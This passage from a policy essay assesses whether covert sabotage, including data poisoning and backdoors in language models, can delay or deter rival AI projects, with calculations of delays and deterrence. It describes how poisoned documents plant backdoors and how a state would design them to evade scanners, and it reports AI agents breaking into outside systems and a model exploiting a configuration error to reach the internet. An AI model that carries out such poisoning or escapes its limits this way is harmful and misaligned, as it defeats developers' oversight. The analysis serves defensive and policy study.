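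Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference, presumably because it compared whole pages and each planted comment was on a different one. Having another model paraphrase web text before training, as some developers do, worked better. It removed gibberish of the kind in the 250-document experiment, but about two thirds of the planted false claims survived. Graf and colleagues also propose removing comments or treating them more strictly than the rest of a page, which would prevent poisoning through comments but not by other routes.

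### Why a checkpoint doesn't cure poisoning

A checkpoint lets a developer go back and redo a faulty calculation. This doesn't help with poisoned data, because the chips correctly calculated the gradient from bad text. Repeating the calculation on trusted machines gives the same answer, so it doesn't reveal the poisoning. If the bad documents are still in the dataset when training resumes, the model will learn the same thing from them again.

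If 250 poisoned documents lie at random positions in the data for a 90-day run, the model trains on one about every nine hours, so almost every checkpoint has absorbed some poison. By day 36 it has trained on 100 documents, which in the experiment was too few to plant a backdoor. A developer who discovers the problem on day 90 and returns to day 36 without cleaning the data will train the model on the other 150 and restore the backdoor. If the developer first finds and deletes those 150, returning to day 36 means repeating 54 days of training. Nobody has tested such a rollback, and the first 100 documents might leave traces that matter later. Graf and colleagues warn that the remedy may be to retrain from scratch.

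A developer who knows the trigger can easily find the poisoned documents with a text search if the trigger appears in them. Otherwise, finding them is very hard. Hu and colleagues point to research in which the trigger never appears in the training data, and their own most effective poison looked like ordinary prose.

Still, a developer that knows about a backdoor may not need to repeat the training run. It could screen the model's inputs for the trigger, if users have no legitimate reason to write it, or keep training on clean data in the hope that the behaviour fades. A backdoor therefore causes a long delay only if the developer decides that these fixes aren't good enough.

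### A weapon that is hard to aim

A saboteur can poison the public web without a break-in, but Graf and colleagues stress that their attacker can't choose which pages a developer will use. Projects that publish their data and filters are the easiest to target, because an attacker can test poison against the same tools. The leading developers, whose projects MAIM is about, mostly keep their data and filters private.

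Poisoned text on the open web may also end up in models trained in the saboteur's own country. Developers anywhere can use Common Crawl, which supplies 97 percent of the documents in one major open dataset and all of those in two others. A Chinese agency that planted poison there could warn Chinese companies what to remove, but every engineer it told could leak the operation. If it told nobody, it would risk poisoning Chinese models too.

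Poisoning is also slow. A crawler has to collect the page, the developer has to build a dataset and start a run, and the model has to train on enough of the poisoned text. In Anthropic's published charts, the models with 250 poisoned documents began to show the backdoor only around the middle of training or later. The model then has to go through later training stages before its release. A government that learned today of a dangerous project could not stop it by poisoning its data, and if it had planted the poison years before, it would have had to guess what would still matter.

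A saboteur could target a model more precisely by infiltrating a company that supplies fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues raise this possibility because developers often buy such data from outside contractors, but they say its feasibility is less well studied. Infiltration would require an agent or an intrusion, which carries much of the risk that poisoning the web avoids.

Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the poison first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. The evidence stays in the dataset, so defenders can still find poison planted today with a detection method invented next year. The point about timing is sound, though as a developer Anthropic has an interest in being hopeful about its own defences.

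### Is the mere claim of a backdoor enough?

Delaney also suggests that China might insert a backdoor into an American training run, or just claim to have done so, and that the United States might then not trust its own models for sensitive purposes. A decisive advantage over other states would depend on using AI for military and strategic tasks, so distrust could prevent the United States from gaining that advantage even if the model worked perfectly. He makes this argument in two sentences, as part of a list he does not wholly endorse, and it covers backdoors from any source, including altered code.

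The argument is strongest for backdoors because they are hard to find by testing. A developer can't try every possible trigger, and benchmark scores stay normal. Detection methods can narrow the search, though. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that, on a backdoored model with seven billion weights, found phrases close to the trigger but not the trigger itself. None of the phrases set off the hidden behaviour, so they would give an investigator a useful lead but no proof.

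A short calculation shows how far a scan can restore confidence. Let *q* be the owner's initial suspicion that the model has a backdoor, and *s* the share of backdoors that the scanner finds. If the scanner never raises false alarms and finds nothing, the remaining probability of a backdoor is

$$\frac{q(1-s)}{q(1-s) + (1-q)}$$

Suppose there is initially a 20 percent chance that a model has a backdoor, and the scanner finds 90 percent of backdoors. A clean scan then lowers that chance to about two percent. But a state would probably design its backdoor to evade known scanners. If the scanner finds only 30 percent of such backdoors, a clean scan lowers the chance only to 15 percent. That risk might be acceptable in a model that plans supply convoys, but hardly in one that controls weapons.

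The owner can also limit the damage without finding the backdoor. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents with few permissions, checking their actions before they take effect, and requiring a person to approve risky ones. Their backdoor would achieve little on an isolated military network, because the agent has to fetch the attacker's program from the internet. A backdoor that makes the agent give subtly bad advice would be harder to contain, but they did not show that poisoned data can plant one. They leave open whether a backdoor that does anything more complex than run a fixed command would last as well as theirs did.

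A bare claim to have planted a backdoor is weaker than a real backdoor. China could easily make the claim and would have a reason to whether or not it was true, so American officials would learn little from it. To be believed, China would have to reveal the trigger and let them watch the model misbehave. They could then block that trigger and search the training data for it, so China would no longer be able to use that backdoor. The demonstration would also prove that China had got in once, and no scan could assure the officials that it hadn't left a second backdoor.

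In that case, the safest response would be to train a new model on data and code the government had checked, and to keep the suspect model away from sensitive work in the meantime. It would be as capable as before and could still do less sensitive work.

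## How long would sabotage set a rival back?

Covert sabotage of a 90-day training run would probably delay a rival by between two weeks and three and a half months. Destroying data centres would set the rival back further, but even in a simulation of large missile strikes, no delay exceeded three years when the attack came in the last year before superintelligence. Whether such delays matter depends on the rival's lead, because a second developer close behind it can offset much of the delay.

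Delay here means how much later a project reaches a given capability than it would have without the attack, which can differ from what the number of lost machines or days offline suggests. A developer with enough spares can lose a thousand chips and still finish on time, while wrong results can set a project back weeks even if the cluster never stops running. Analysts disagree about how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme partly because lost uranium production and lost expansion of the plant imply different delays. An attack may also cause no overall delay if something else was already holding the project up. If a model is due to finish training in early May but the data centre that will run it opens in early July, finishing training 54 days late changes little.

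### A 90-day run with 40 bad days

Suppose an intruder starts to corrupt a 90-day run on day 20, and engineers discover this on day 60. They stop the run and spend 14 days working out what happened and cleaning the system. They still have a clean checkpoint from day 20, so on day 74 they resume from it with 70 days of work left. The run ends on day 144, which is 54 days late, because 40 days of work were spoiled and diagnosis and repair took another 14.

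In general, the delay is

$$D = (t_{found} - t_{clean}) + R$$

where $t_{found}$ is the day of discovery, $t_{clean}$ the day of the latest clean checkpoint, and *R* the time for diagnosis and repair. The table keeps *R* at 14 days.

| When engineers discover the corruption | Delay with a clean checkpoint from day 20 | Delay if they have to start again |
|---|---|---|
| Day 21 | 15 days | 35 days |
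| Day 40 | 34 days | 54 days |
| Day 60 | 54 days | 74 days |
| Day 90, as the run ends | 84 days | 104 days |
| Day 150, two months after it ends | 144 days | 164 days |

Missing checkpoints add only 20 days to the delay here because the corruption began early. If it had begun on day 70, restarting from scratch would waste 70 days of good work.

Sabotage discovered during a run of this length could not cause a six-month delay, the shortest that Delaney counts. With a clean checkpoint from day 20, the corruption would have to stay hidden until about day 188 to cause that delay, more than three months after the run should have ended. By then the developer would have tested the model and probably put it to use. Longer runs are more exposed. If the developer discovered the sabotage on the last day of a 180-day run and had to start again, the run would finish 194 days late.

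The formula assumes that engineers know which checkpoint is clean, but they may have to find out. Suppose they have 60 daily checkpoints and the corruption was continuous once it began. They can search for its start by repeating a short stretch of training from the day-30 checkpoint on clean machines. If the results match the original records, the corruption began later, and they try day 45. If not, they try day 15. Each test halves the range, so six tests are enough. An intruder who corrupted the run only occasionally could mislead this search, and the engineers might have to go back further than necessary to be safe.

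A cautious developer would lose the full 54 days. If the errors had wasted half of the 40 days but left nothing harmful in the weights, the engineers could continue from day 60 and finish only 34 days late. To do that after an attack by a foreign state, they would need to be very confident in their diagnosis.

A second team training a comparable model on separate machines can reduce the loss. If it is 20 days behind the first, the project reaches the capability 20 days late instead of 54, provided the intruder didn't corrupt both runs. But few developers would start a second run purely as insurance. Splitting one cluster equally between two runs would make each take about 180 days, so the developer would accept a guaranteed 90-day delay to avoid a possible 54-day one. A parallel run helps mainly when someone else, such as a competing company, is doing one anyway.

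### What if missiles destroyed most of the chips?

A quantitative model of open strikes on AI computing gives an idea of what far greater destruction would achieve. It works in four steps.

1. It sets a target for *effective compute*, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A new method that gets the same result from half the computation doubles the effective compute.
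2. It forecasts how much computing capacity the United States and China will have. China's share of the world total starts at about 14 percent and falls to 9 percent by the date of the strike, on the assumption that Washington partly closes off legal imports, smuggling and remote access.
3. It estimates how fast algorithms improve, using a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a research group, in which more computing power speeds up research.
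4. It removes some of the capacity and calculates how much later the country reaches the target.

The lightest strikes destroy either 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing capacity or the factories that make and package advanced chips. Medium strikes destroy both. The heaviest strikes destroy 90 percent of capacity at the start and then 90 percent of whatever comes online each month.

Destroying existing capacity alone barely changes the timetable, even at 90 percent, because so much new capacity keeps arriving. A simple calculation, separate from the model, shows how this works. Suppose that capacity multiplies by *G* each year, that an attacker destroys a share *x* of what exists today, and that construction continues as planned. After *t* years the country has $G^t - x$ times today's capacity instead of $G^t$. A project that needs *K* times today's capacity therefore has to wait an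 extra

$$D = \frac{\ln(1 + x/K)}{\ln G}$$

years. The table applies this to the loss of 90 percent. The fastest and slowest growth rates come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, as Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes it. In that scenario, capacity grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and roughly 1.6-fold a year later in the decade.

| Growth in capacity | Delay for a project that needs today's capacity | Delay for a project that needs the capacity planned for next year |
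|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 5 months | 1 month |
| Twofold a year | 11 months | 6 months |
| 1.6-fold a year | 16 months | 11 months |

Attacks on chip factories reduce future computing capacity. In the strike model, the longest delay they cause is nearly ten times the longest from attacks on existing data centres. But they have to come early, because by the time powerful models have given a government a strong reason to attack, its rival already has most of the chips it needs. Combining the two kinds of strike mainly keeps them effective for longer. Continuing to destroy new data centres as they open works best, because each loss slows research more as the remaining capacity approaches zero.

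In the model's scenarios, an attack in the last year of development never delayed the rival by more than three years. The model's author roughly estimates a delay of one to five years from strikes in general, and the longer delays presumably come from earlier attacks. A serious campaign would have to hit several dozen sites in a nuclear-armed country.

These results don't measure covert sabotage, whose effectiveness the author regards as unknown. They do suggest that an intruder who only breaks chips would gain very little, since covert methods could hardly destroy 90 percent of a country's capacity. But three years is not a strict upper limit for covert sabotage, because the model assumes that the surviving chips work correctly and that researchers keep what they have learned. An intruder who falsified small experiments might lead researchers to abandon a good idea or spend months on a bad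 one, and buying more chips would not recover that time.

Secrecy also keeps the victim from responding, since a government that doesn't know about an attack won't seize computing capacity to make up for it. This advantage ends once the attack is discovered, and the author expects cyberattacks to become less effective after a few prominent incidents because each one exposes a flaw the victim can fix.

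### Would the victim really rebuild so quickly?

The strike model assumes that the victim keeps to its construction plans, whatever the cost. Its author concedes that missile strikes would frighten private investors and insurers, so the government might have to pay instead. Materials could also run short. *Data centers at risk* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, warns that small shortages of copper or transformer steel can delay data centres by years. If shortages cut growth from fivefold to twofold a year, losing 90 percent of today's capacity would cause a delay of six months, instead of one month, for a project that needs next year's capacity. Covert sabotage would disrupt construction much less, so steady growth is a safer assumption in that case.

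The assumption about software is harder to judge. In the model, AI does more and more of the research, so algorithms improve very quickly near the end and the victim needs fewer chips to reach the target. If algorithms kept improving slowly instead, replacing lost capacity would matter more, and the same strike would cause a longer delay.

AI research is now partly automated. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every human workday. But more than half of the agents' successes on four- to eight-hour tasks needed human intervention, and people still chose what to work on. Greater automation would help a victim of sabotage in some ways and hurt it in others. The agents run on chips, so a developer that loses computing capacity also loses some of its capacity to do research.

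Nationalisation makes the largest difference in the model. In the same month as the strike, the government gives nine tenths of the surviving capacity to the leading company, which uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike. Suppose the company had a quarter of the country's capacity before the strike. If the strike destroys 90 percent of capacity everywhere, the company has 2.5 percent of the original total without the transfer and 9 percent with it. If the strike destroys only half, the company has 45 percent after the transfer, nearly twice its share of the original total before the strike.

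One month is optimistic, because the government would need legal authority and engineers would have to adapt the company's software to machines of different designs at scattered sites. Harris and Harris warn that a national project built with existing components could contain Chinese "trojan horses", and that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. They don't think this is a reason to give up on such a project, but a government that had just suffered sabotage would want to inspect the machines before using them for its most important run. If the inspection took six months, the transfer would do little to shorten a six-month delay.

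### What did OpenAI's pauses cost?

OpenAI interrupted part of its training twice in 2026, which offers weak evidence of how far a stoppage lasting weeks sets a developer back. On 20 July it shut down a service that its training depended on, after AI agents in a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it added restrictions on Astra, a forthcoming model that showed signs of exceptional hacking ability.

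OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced the two-week pause on 18 August, says the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says it restarted on 28 August. If that run stopped on 20 July, it lost 39 days. Astra came out on 3 September, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports, 45 days after the first shutdown.

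The most useful evidence is that OpenAI moved most of the idle chips to other models. In the week after 7 August, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent. OpenAI calculates that the rise offset about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the work OpenAI analysed, and that total use fell by only about two percent.

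Work on other models doesn't advance Astra directly, but some of it probably produced methods that Astra's successors could use. In August, researchers who ran experiments averaged more of them than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company had acquired many more chips in that time. A sabotaged developer could reassign its chips in the same way while it investigated, if it still trusted them. A two-week stoppage on one model may therefore delay the whole project by less than two weeks.

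The second stoppage followed an incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Losing internal use matters because OpenAI's researchers rely on these models for much of their daily work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent the pause having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found.

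It is hard to tell how much delay either stoppage caused. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when Astra would otherwise have been released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the release date as unclear even before the restrictions of 7 August. A release date is also a poor guide to when a model reached a given capability, since OpenAI had seen signs of Astra's hacking ability nearly four weeks before it released the model.

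Comparing OpenAI with its nearest competitor doesn't help much either. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks over similar incidents, so both companies could have lost a month without the gap between them changing. Nearly all the figures come from OpenAI, which would like to look both careful and unhindered.

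The pauses probably set OpenAI back less than sabotage of the same length would have. OpenAI knew why it had stopped, chose which work to halt, and spent the time on improvements it would have needed anyway. In its public accounts, it doesn't report discarding any corrupted weights. Discarded work makes up 40 of the 54 days lost in the 90-day example, and a voluntary pause involves no such loss.

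The new safeguards can also slow later training runs. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computation needed to run the monitored models. If that increase applied to all the computation in a 90-day run, and the developer had no extra chips, the run would take 108 days. The actual delay would be shorter because monitoring covers only part of the work. Still, the precautions prompted by a one-day attack might delay later runs more than the damage itself.

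### How large is the lead?

A delay changes who finishes first only if it is longer than the victim's lead. Forethought considers China well behind the United States in both computing capacity and the ability to improve algorithms. The scenario it discusses gives the United States 80 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 8 percent before an imagined agreement around 2030. One can convert that tenfold gap into time. If China's capacity grew fivefold a year, it would need

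$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 5} \approx 1.4$$

years, or about 17 months, to reach the present American level. At twofold growth it would need 40 months.

The lead in model capability may be much shorter. Chinese developers can learn from published research and from the models that American companies release, and they can try to get more out of fewer chips. Comparing when each country's released models reach the same test score measures capability more directly, but it misses unreleased models. When developers hold models back for a month or more, that delay alone makes an estimated lead of a few months very uncertain.

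The effect of a 54-day delay would depend heavily on the victim's true lead. With a lead of one month, the victim would fall 24 days behind. A six-month lead would shrink to a little over four months, and a 17-month lead to about 15. If a saboteur thinks its rival's lead is equally likely to be anything from zero to six months, the delay would have about a 30 percent chance of eliminating it. If the saboteur instead believes the lead is between one and two years, the chance is zero.

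The United States also has more than one leading developer. If sabotage delays the first by *D* months and the next is *g* months behind it and unharmed, the country reaches the capability late by only

$$D_{country} = \min(D, g)$$

months. A six-month delay to a company whose closest American competitor is two months behind would therefore delay the United States by two months. To meet Delaney's condition, a saboteur would have to delay every American developer within six months of the leader. A flaw in software that they all use might make that possible, but separate intrusions would each have to succeed at about the same time. This protection would be weaker under nationalisation, which could leave the country with a single project to sabotage.

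The value of delaying a rival by a few months depends on what happens at the end of the race. The MAIM argument assumes that a rival's superintelligence would leave a state nearly powerless. If so, even a brief lead could be decisive, but only if the leader can turn it into power before others catch up.

Forethought discusses how fast an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, might happen. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing capacity would make one about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase would shorten a year-long explosion to about two weeks. A rival two months behind would still have time to react to a year-long explosion, but a two-week one would be over before the rival caught up.

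*Against racing to AGI* doubts that even an intelligence explosion would give the leader a decisive advantage, because the leader would also have to keep control of its own AI systems. But the paper notes that operations less ambitious than stealing weights could erase a substantial part of a developer's lead. If advanced AI takes many years to spread through armies and economies, sabotage that erased a two-month lead would achieve little, because the lead itself would give little advantage.

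A delayed developer may also make up some of the lost time. With capacity growing fivefold a year, a project that stopped for six months would resume with about 2.2 times as many chips. If computing power were its only constraint, it could finish the remaining work in less than half the time it had planned. Its rival would also have more chips by then, but would have gained less than six months on the delayed developer.

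## Can unreliable sabotage deter a rival?

Unreliable sabotage can make a race to superintelligence slower and more expensive, but it probably can't persuade a determined government to give up. If a successful attack delays the project by only a few weeks, the government has little reason not to risk one. The main defence of MAIM against its critics, by Hendrycks and Khoja, therefore relies mostly on open attacks, which would do the target far more damage and could start a war.

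### What the target has to believe

A threat of sabotage deters a government only if it believes that sabotage would probably work, that its rival would carry out the threat, and that stopping would keep it safe.

Suppose that the government gains *G* if its project finishes and loses *C* if sabotage ends the project, both compared with not racing at all. Let *p* be the chance that the rival attacks and succeeds. On average, racing then brings

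$$(1-p)\,G - p\,C$$

This is negative, and the threat deters, only when

$$p > \frac{G}{G+C}$$

The rival has to notice the project in time, decide to attack, and succeed. If the government puts those chances at 80, 70 and 60 percent, the combined chance *p* is about 34 percent, which is enough to deter the government only if the loss is at least about twice the gain. The table shows how the *p* needed for deterrence changes with the size of the loss, for a gain of 100 in arbitrary units.

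| Loss if sabotage succeeds | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 25 | 80% |
| 5 | 95% |

Covert sabotage belongs near the bottom of the table. A developer whose training run finishes 54 days late has wasted computation and salaries, but it still has its chips, its staff and most of its knowledge.

Even 95 percent may be too low, because the formula assumes that a sabotaged project never finishes. If it finishes late, the government still gets the prize, minus a loss *L* from the delay. Racing then brings *G* − *pL* on average, which is positive even if sabotage is certain, unless *L* is larger than *G*. That could happen if the delay let a rival finish first and made the spending pointless. A short delay to a project with a long lead would cause a much smaller loss.

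Stopping has a price too. If the government expects to lose *S* by stopping, perhaps because its rival will quietly carry on, the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{G+S}{G+C}$$

If a rival would gain 100 by succeeding and lose 100 if sabotaged, a loss of 50 from stopping (*S*) raises the chance of successful sabotage needed for deterrence from 50 to 75 percent. If the rival loses as much by stopping as by being sabotaged, no threat will work.

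High stakes also make deterrence harder under MAIM. If superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else, a rival has a strong motive to attack, which makes its threat believable. But the state building it also has more to gain, so deterring it requires a higher chance of loss. If the loss is 100, raising the gain from 100 to 1,000 raises the required chance from 50 to 91 percent. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that the stakes are so high. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that even a state with far better AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, a weaker threat would be enough to deter, but rivals would also have less reason to make one.

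### Would stopping be any better than being sabotaged?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected in a 2025 essay, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, that halting AI development leaves a state with essentially the same result as being attacked, "loss of the program" (as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja). A government facing that choice might as well race and hope that the attack fails.

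*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reaches a similar conclusion by separating two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial convinces a state that its project will fail, while deterrence by punishment convinces it that even success would leave it worse off. Sabotage is a form of denial, which has to be nearly certain to discourage a state that thinks its survival is at stake. MIRI expects sabotage only to delay a project, since developers can go back to an earlier version of the model and attacks would miss much of the hardware. To deter a rival, a state would then have to threaten punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and this would carry a much greater risk of war.

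In two tabletop exercises, players acting for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both sides kept making progress, but more slowly. The essay's author had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development altogether. A few games are weak evidence, especially since their designers had to decide how well sabotage works, but the results are consistent with the delays of weeks or months that covert methods would probably cause.

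Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a state races regardless. Gradually stronger interference would show how alarmed its rivals are. Threats tied to the most dangerous methods, such as handing AI research over to AI entirely, might push it towards safer ones. Protecting its project would use up money and talent. If it ignored every warning, it would reveal its intentions, and others could then justify sterner action. They don't believe any state that foresaw all this would race at all costs.

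Of their arguments, the one about the cost of protection applies best to unreliable sabotage. A developer has to guard against every plausible intrusion, including many that would have failed, and the cost of OpenAI's expanded monitoring suggests that this burden can be substantial. But slowing a race achieves less than preventing one, and a developer that already has good protection has less to fear from the next threat.

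The reply also depends on a government being able to stop its own companies. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that American officials could not legally cut the electricity fast enough to an AI system that had escaped its developer's control. If the company refused to cooperate, officials would realistically have to go to court. A government giving in to a foreign threat would have more time and other means of persuasion than in that emergency, but its promise to stop is still less valuable if it would need a judge to enforce it. Colgan and colleagues also note that backup power kept data centres running in two recent cases when they lost their grid connection, so a saboteur who cuts the power lines can't count on stopping the computers.

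### Five projects, one flaw

A state with several leading developers is harder to deter, because its rival has to stop all of them. Suppose there are five projects and that an attack on each has an 80 percent chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that all five attacks succeed is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

To have an 80 percent chance of stopping all five developers, the saboteur would need about a 96 percent chance of stopping each one, assuming the attacks were independent. In practice they would not be, because the first developer to discover an intrusion could warn the other four.

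Shared software can reverse this advantage. If all five projects use the same library, a flaw in it might give the saboteur, say, a 60 percent chance of disabling them all, even though this attack is less reliable than each of the separate attacks. The hidden Chinese components that Harris and Harris fear would have a similar effect. But a single update could also close the flaw for all five.

The saboteur can also try again. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is about 83 percent. But a single success may delay the project by only a few weeks. To hold a project back for years, the saboteur has to keep succeeding against engineers who learn from each attack they discover.

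### A threat that nobody can see

A government can display a missile without making it less useful, but if it reveals a flaw in a rival's training software, the rival will fix it. If it keeps the flaw secret, the rival has no reason to be afraid. The people who proposed MAIM advised in TIME that the United States should make its threat clear in advance, but announcing a threat doesn't prove that a state can carry it out.

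A state might sometimes gain by demonstrating an attack, even if it loses that way into the rival's cluster. Suppose it has three independent ways in, each with a 40 percent chance of working when needed. The chance that at least one works is 78 percent. If the state demonstrates one and the rival closes it, the chance falls to 64 percent. The demonstration could still be worthwhile if the rival had previously put the chance at 20 percent. But a rival that has just learned of an intrusion will inspect much more than the one flaw, and if it closes a second way in, the chance falls to 40 percent.

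Secret access to a rival's cluster also works poorly as a lasting threat, because a routine software update can cut it off at any time, whereas a missile can sit in a silo for years. An intelligence agency that fears losing its access has a reason to use it early, before the rival has crossed a red line or received a warning.

A failed attack that the target discovers weakens deterrence further. Suppose a government thinks its rival's attacks are equally likely to be good, with an 80 percent chance of success, or poor, with a 20 percent chance. It expects a 50 percent success rate. After seeing one attack fail, it should think there is an 80 percent chance that the attacks are poor, which lowers the success rate it expects to 32 percent.

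Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that early, limited attacks could serve as warnings, as does Delaney. That works only if the target recognises the attack, so a covert saboteur would have to admit to it, at least in private, with enough detail to be believed.

Secrecy mainly protects the attacker. Mueller, writing in the same collection as Kreps and colleagues, observes that a state's threats to retaliate for attacks on its AI projects are weaker when those attacks are covert. A state that expects to avoid blame will be more willing to commit sabotage, but its rival will also be less aware of the danger.

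In the historical precedents, attackers mostly used sabotage to obstruct projects that were already under way. That was the aim in all three cases cited in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*: American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Germany's in the Second World War, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Iran went on enriching uranium and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons, so the threat of further sabotage didn't persuade either of them to stop.

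### When should a rival attack?

A threat also needs a trigger that both sides can recognise. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence, in which the event that triggers retaliation is unmistakable and visible in time to respond. AI improves gradually, so a developer can advance in steps each too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

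MIRI adds technical reasons why the line is hard to draw. A model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, whatever its developer intended. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after training. A foreign government has to judge all of this from a distance. Jason Ross Arnold's AI Frontiers essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that MAIM depends on states observing each other's progress, and that this is harder than its proponents acknowledge.

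*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that one line is clear enough, the point at which a large fleet of AI systems develops the next generation without human researchers. They expect this stage to last months or years before it produces superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. If that line proved too late, inspections could help states agree on an earlier one. They respond to the circularity objection by saying they expect deterrence to start with ordinary espionage and develop into formal verification.

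Espionage is a reasonable place to start, but the threshold for attacking is less clear than has been suggested. AI agents already do much of the work at OpenAI under human direction. Nobody can say how much more they would have to do before a rival should attack, and a state that waits until no human is involved may have little time left to act.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, both of which a rival can monitor more easily. This would delay many ordinary benefits of AI, which MIRI accepts because it favours preventing advanced AI development altogether. Covert corruption of training runs would also have almost no role, since there would be no dangerous runs to corrupt.

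### Does the case for MAIM need covert sabotage?

The critics also doubt that a state would carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the victim could deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review suggested that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war, or they might stay in the race by stealing the model instead.

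The RAND critics also think open attack is impractical. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their view that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The number of targets is disputable, since the strike model behind the delay estimates required only several dozen. But even several dozen missile strikes on a nuclear-armed country would be extraordinarily risky. Mazarr and his colleagues also suspect that a state that reached superintelligence quickly could use it to block the attack.

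Hendrycks and Khoja say that much of this criticism judges MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, a state doesn't need to survive a first strike or prove who launched one, because it disrupts a rival's project before the project becomes dangerous. They expect military cyber units to prepare such attacks anyway, because that is their job. They regard a bid for total dominance as aggression that justifies sabotage in self-defence, and they think attitudes will change as governments grasp the stakes.

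These answers explain why a state might want to attack. Their evidence that an attack could succeed is mostly about exposed data centres and fragile supply chains. Only the evidence of lax laboratory security concerns covert methods.

Most of their case would therefore survive even if covert sabotage were useless. But it would then rest on threats of missiles and blockades, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* considers dangerously unstable. The quieter steps on the escalation ladder are meant to give governments other options before that point. If those steps don't work, an alarmed government will move past them sooner.

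About a month after attacking Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, Iran named several American technology companies as possible targets and openly threatened a $30 billion Stargate data centre in the United Arab Emirates, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026). Iran didn't carry out that threat, but its earlier attacks had shown what it could do. Those attacks didn't reduce its ability to strike again, because the owner of a data centre can't quickly protect a building against drones.

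Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that China would then delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance of all three. The estimates are his personal judgements, and they cover open attacks as well as covert ones, so the figure for covert sabotage alone should be lower.

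### Can uncertainty deter by itself?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague threat can deter a rival. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO's borders. Russia can't be sure what would lead NATO to shoot one down, but it would probably behave more aggressively if it knew that NATO never would.

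Even a small chance of nuclear attack can deter a state because the loss would be so large. If the loss from an attack would be a hundred times what the state hopes to gain, a one percent chance is enough. A vague threat to spoil some weeks of training doesn't deter in the same way, because the loss is much smaller. Uncertainty about the odds doesn't strengthen the threat for a government that simply weighs average gains and losses. If it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is equally likely to be 10 or 70 percent, it should act as though the chance were 40 percent.

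Governments often worry more about losses than about equal gains, and MIRI counts this in MAIM's favour. If a government gives losses double weight, the chance of successful sabotage needed to deter it falls from 50 to 33 percent when the gain and the loss are equal. When the loss is only a twentieth of the gain, it falls from 95 to 91 percent, which hardly helps. Caution can also weaken deterrence, because a government that fears a rival's superintelligence more than losing its own project may regard racing as safer.

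A false belief about sabotage can deter a rival as well as a true one. Mueller, in a contribution to Kreps and colleagues, emphasises that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whatever the technical facts. If American officials greatly overestimated China's ability to corrupt training runs, they might hold back. But they could also harden every cluster or attack first, and China could not control which they chose.

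### Should states leave their projects exposed?

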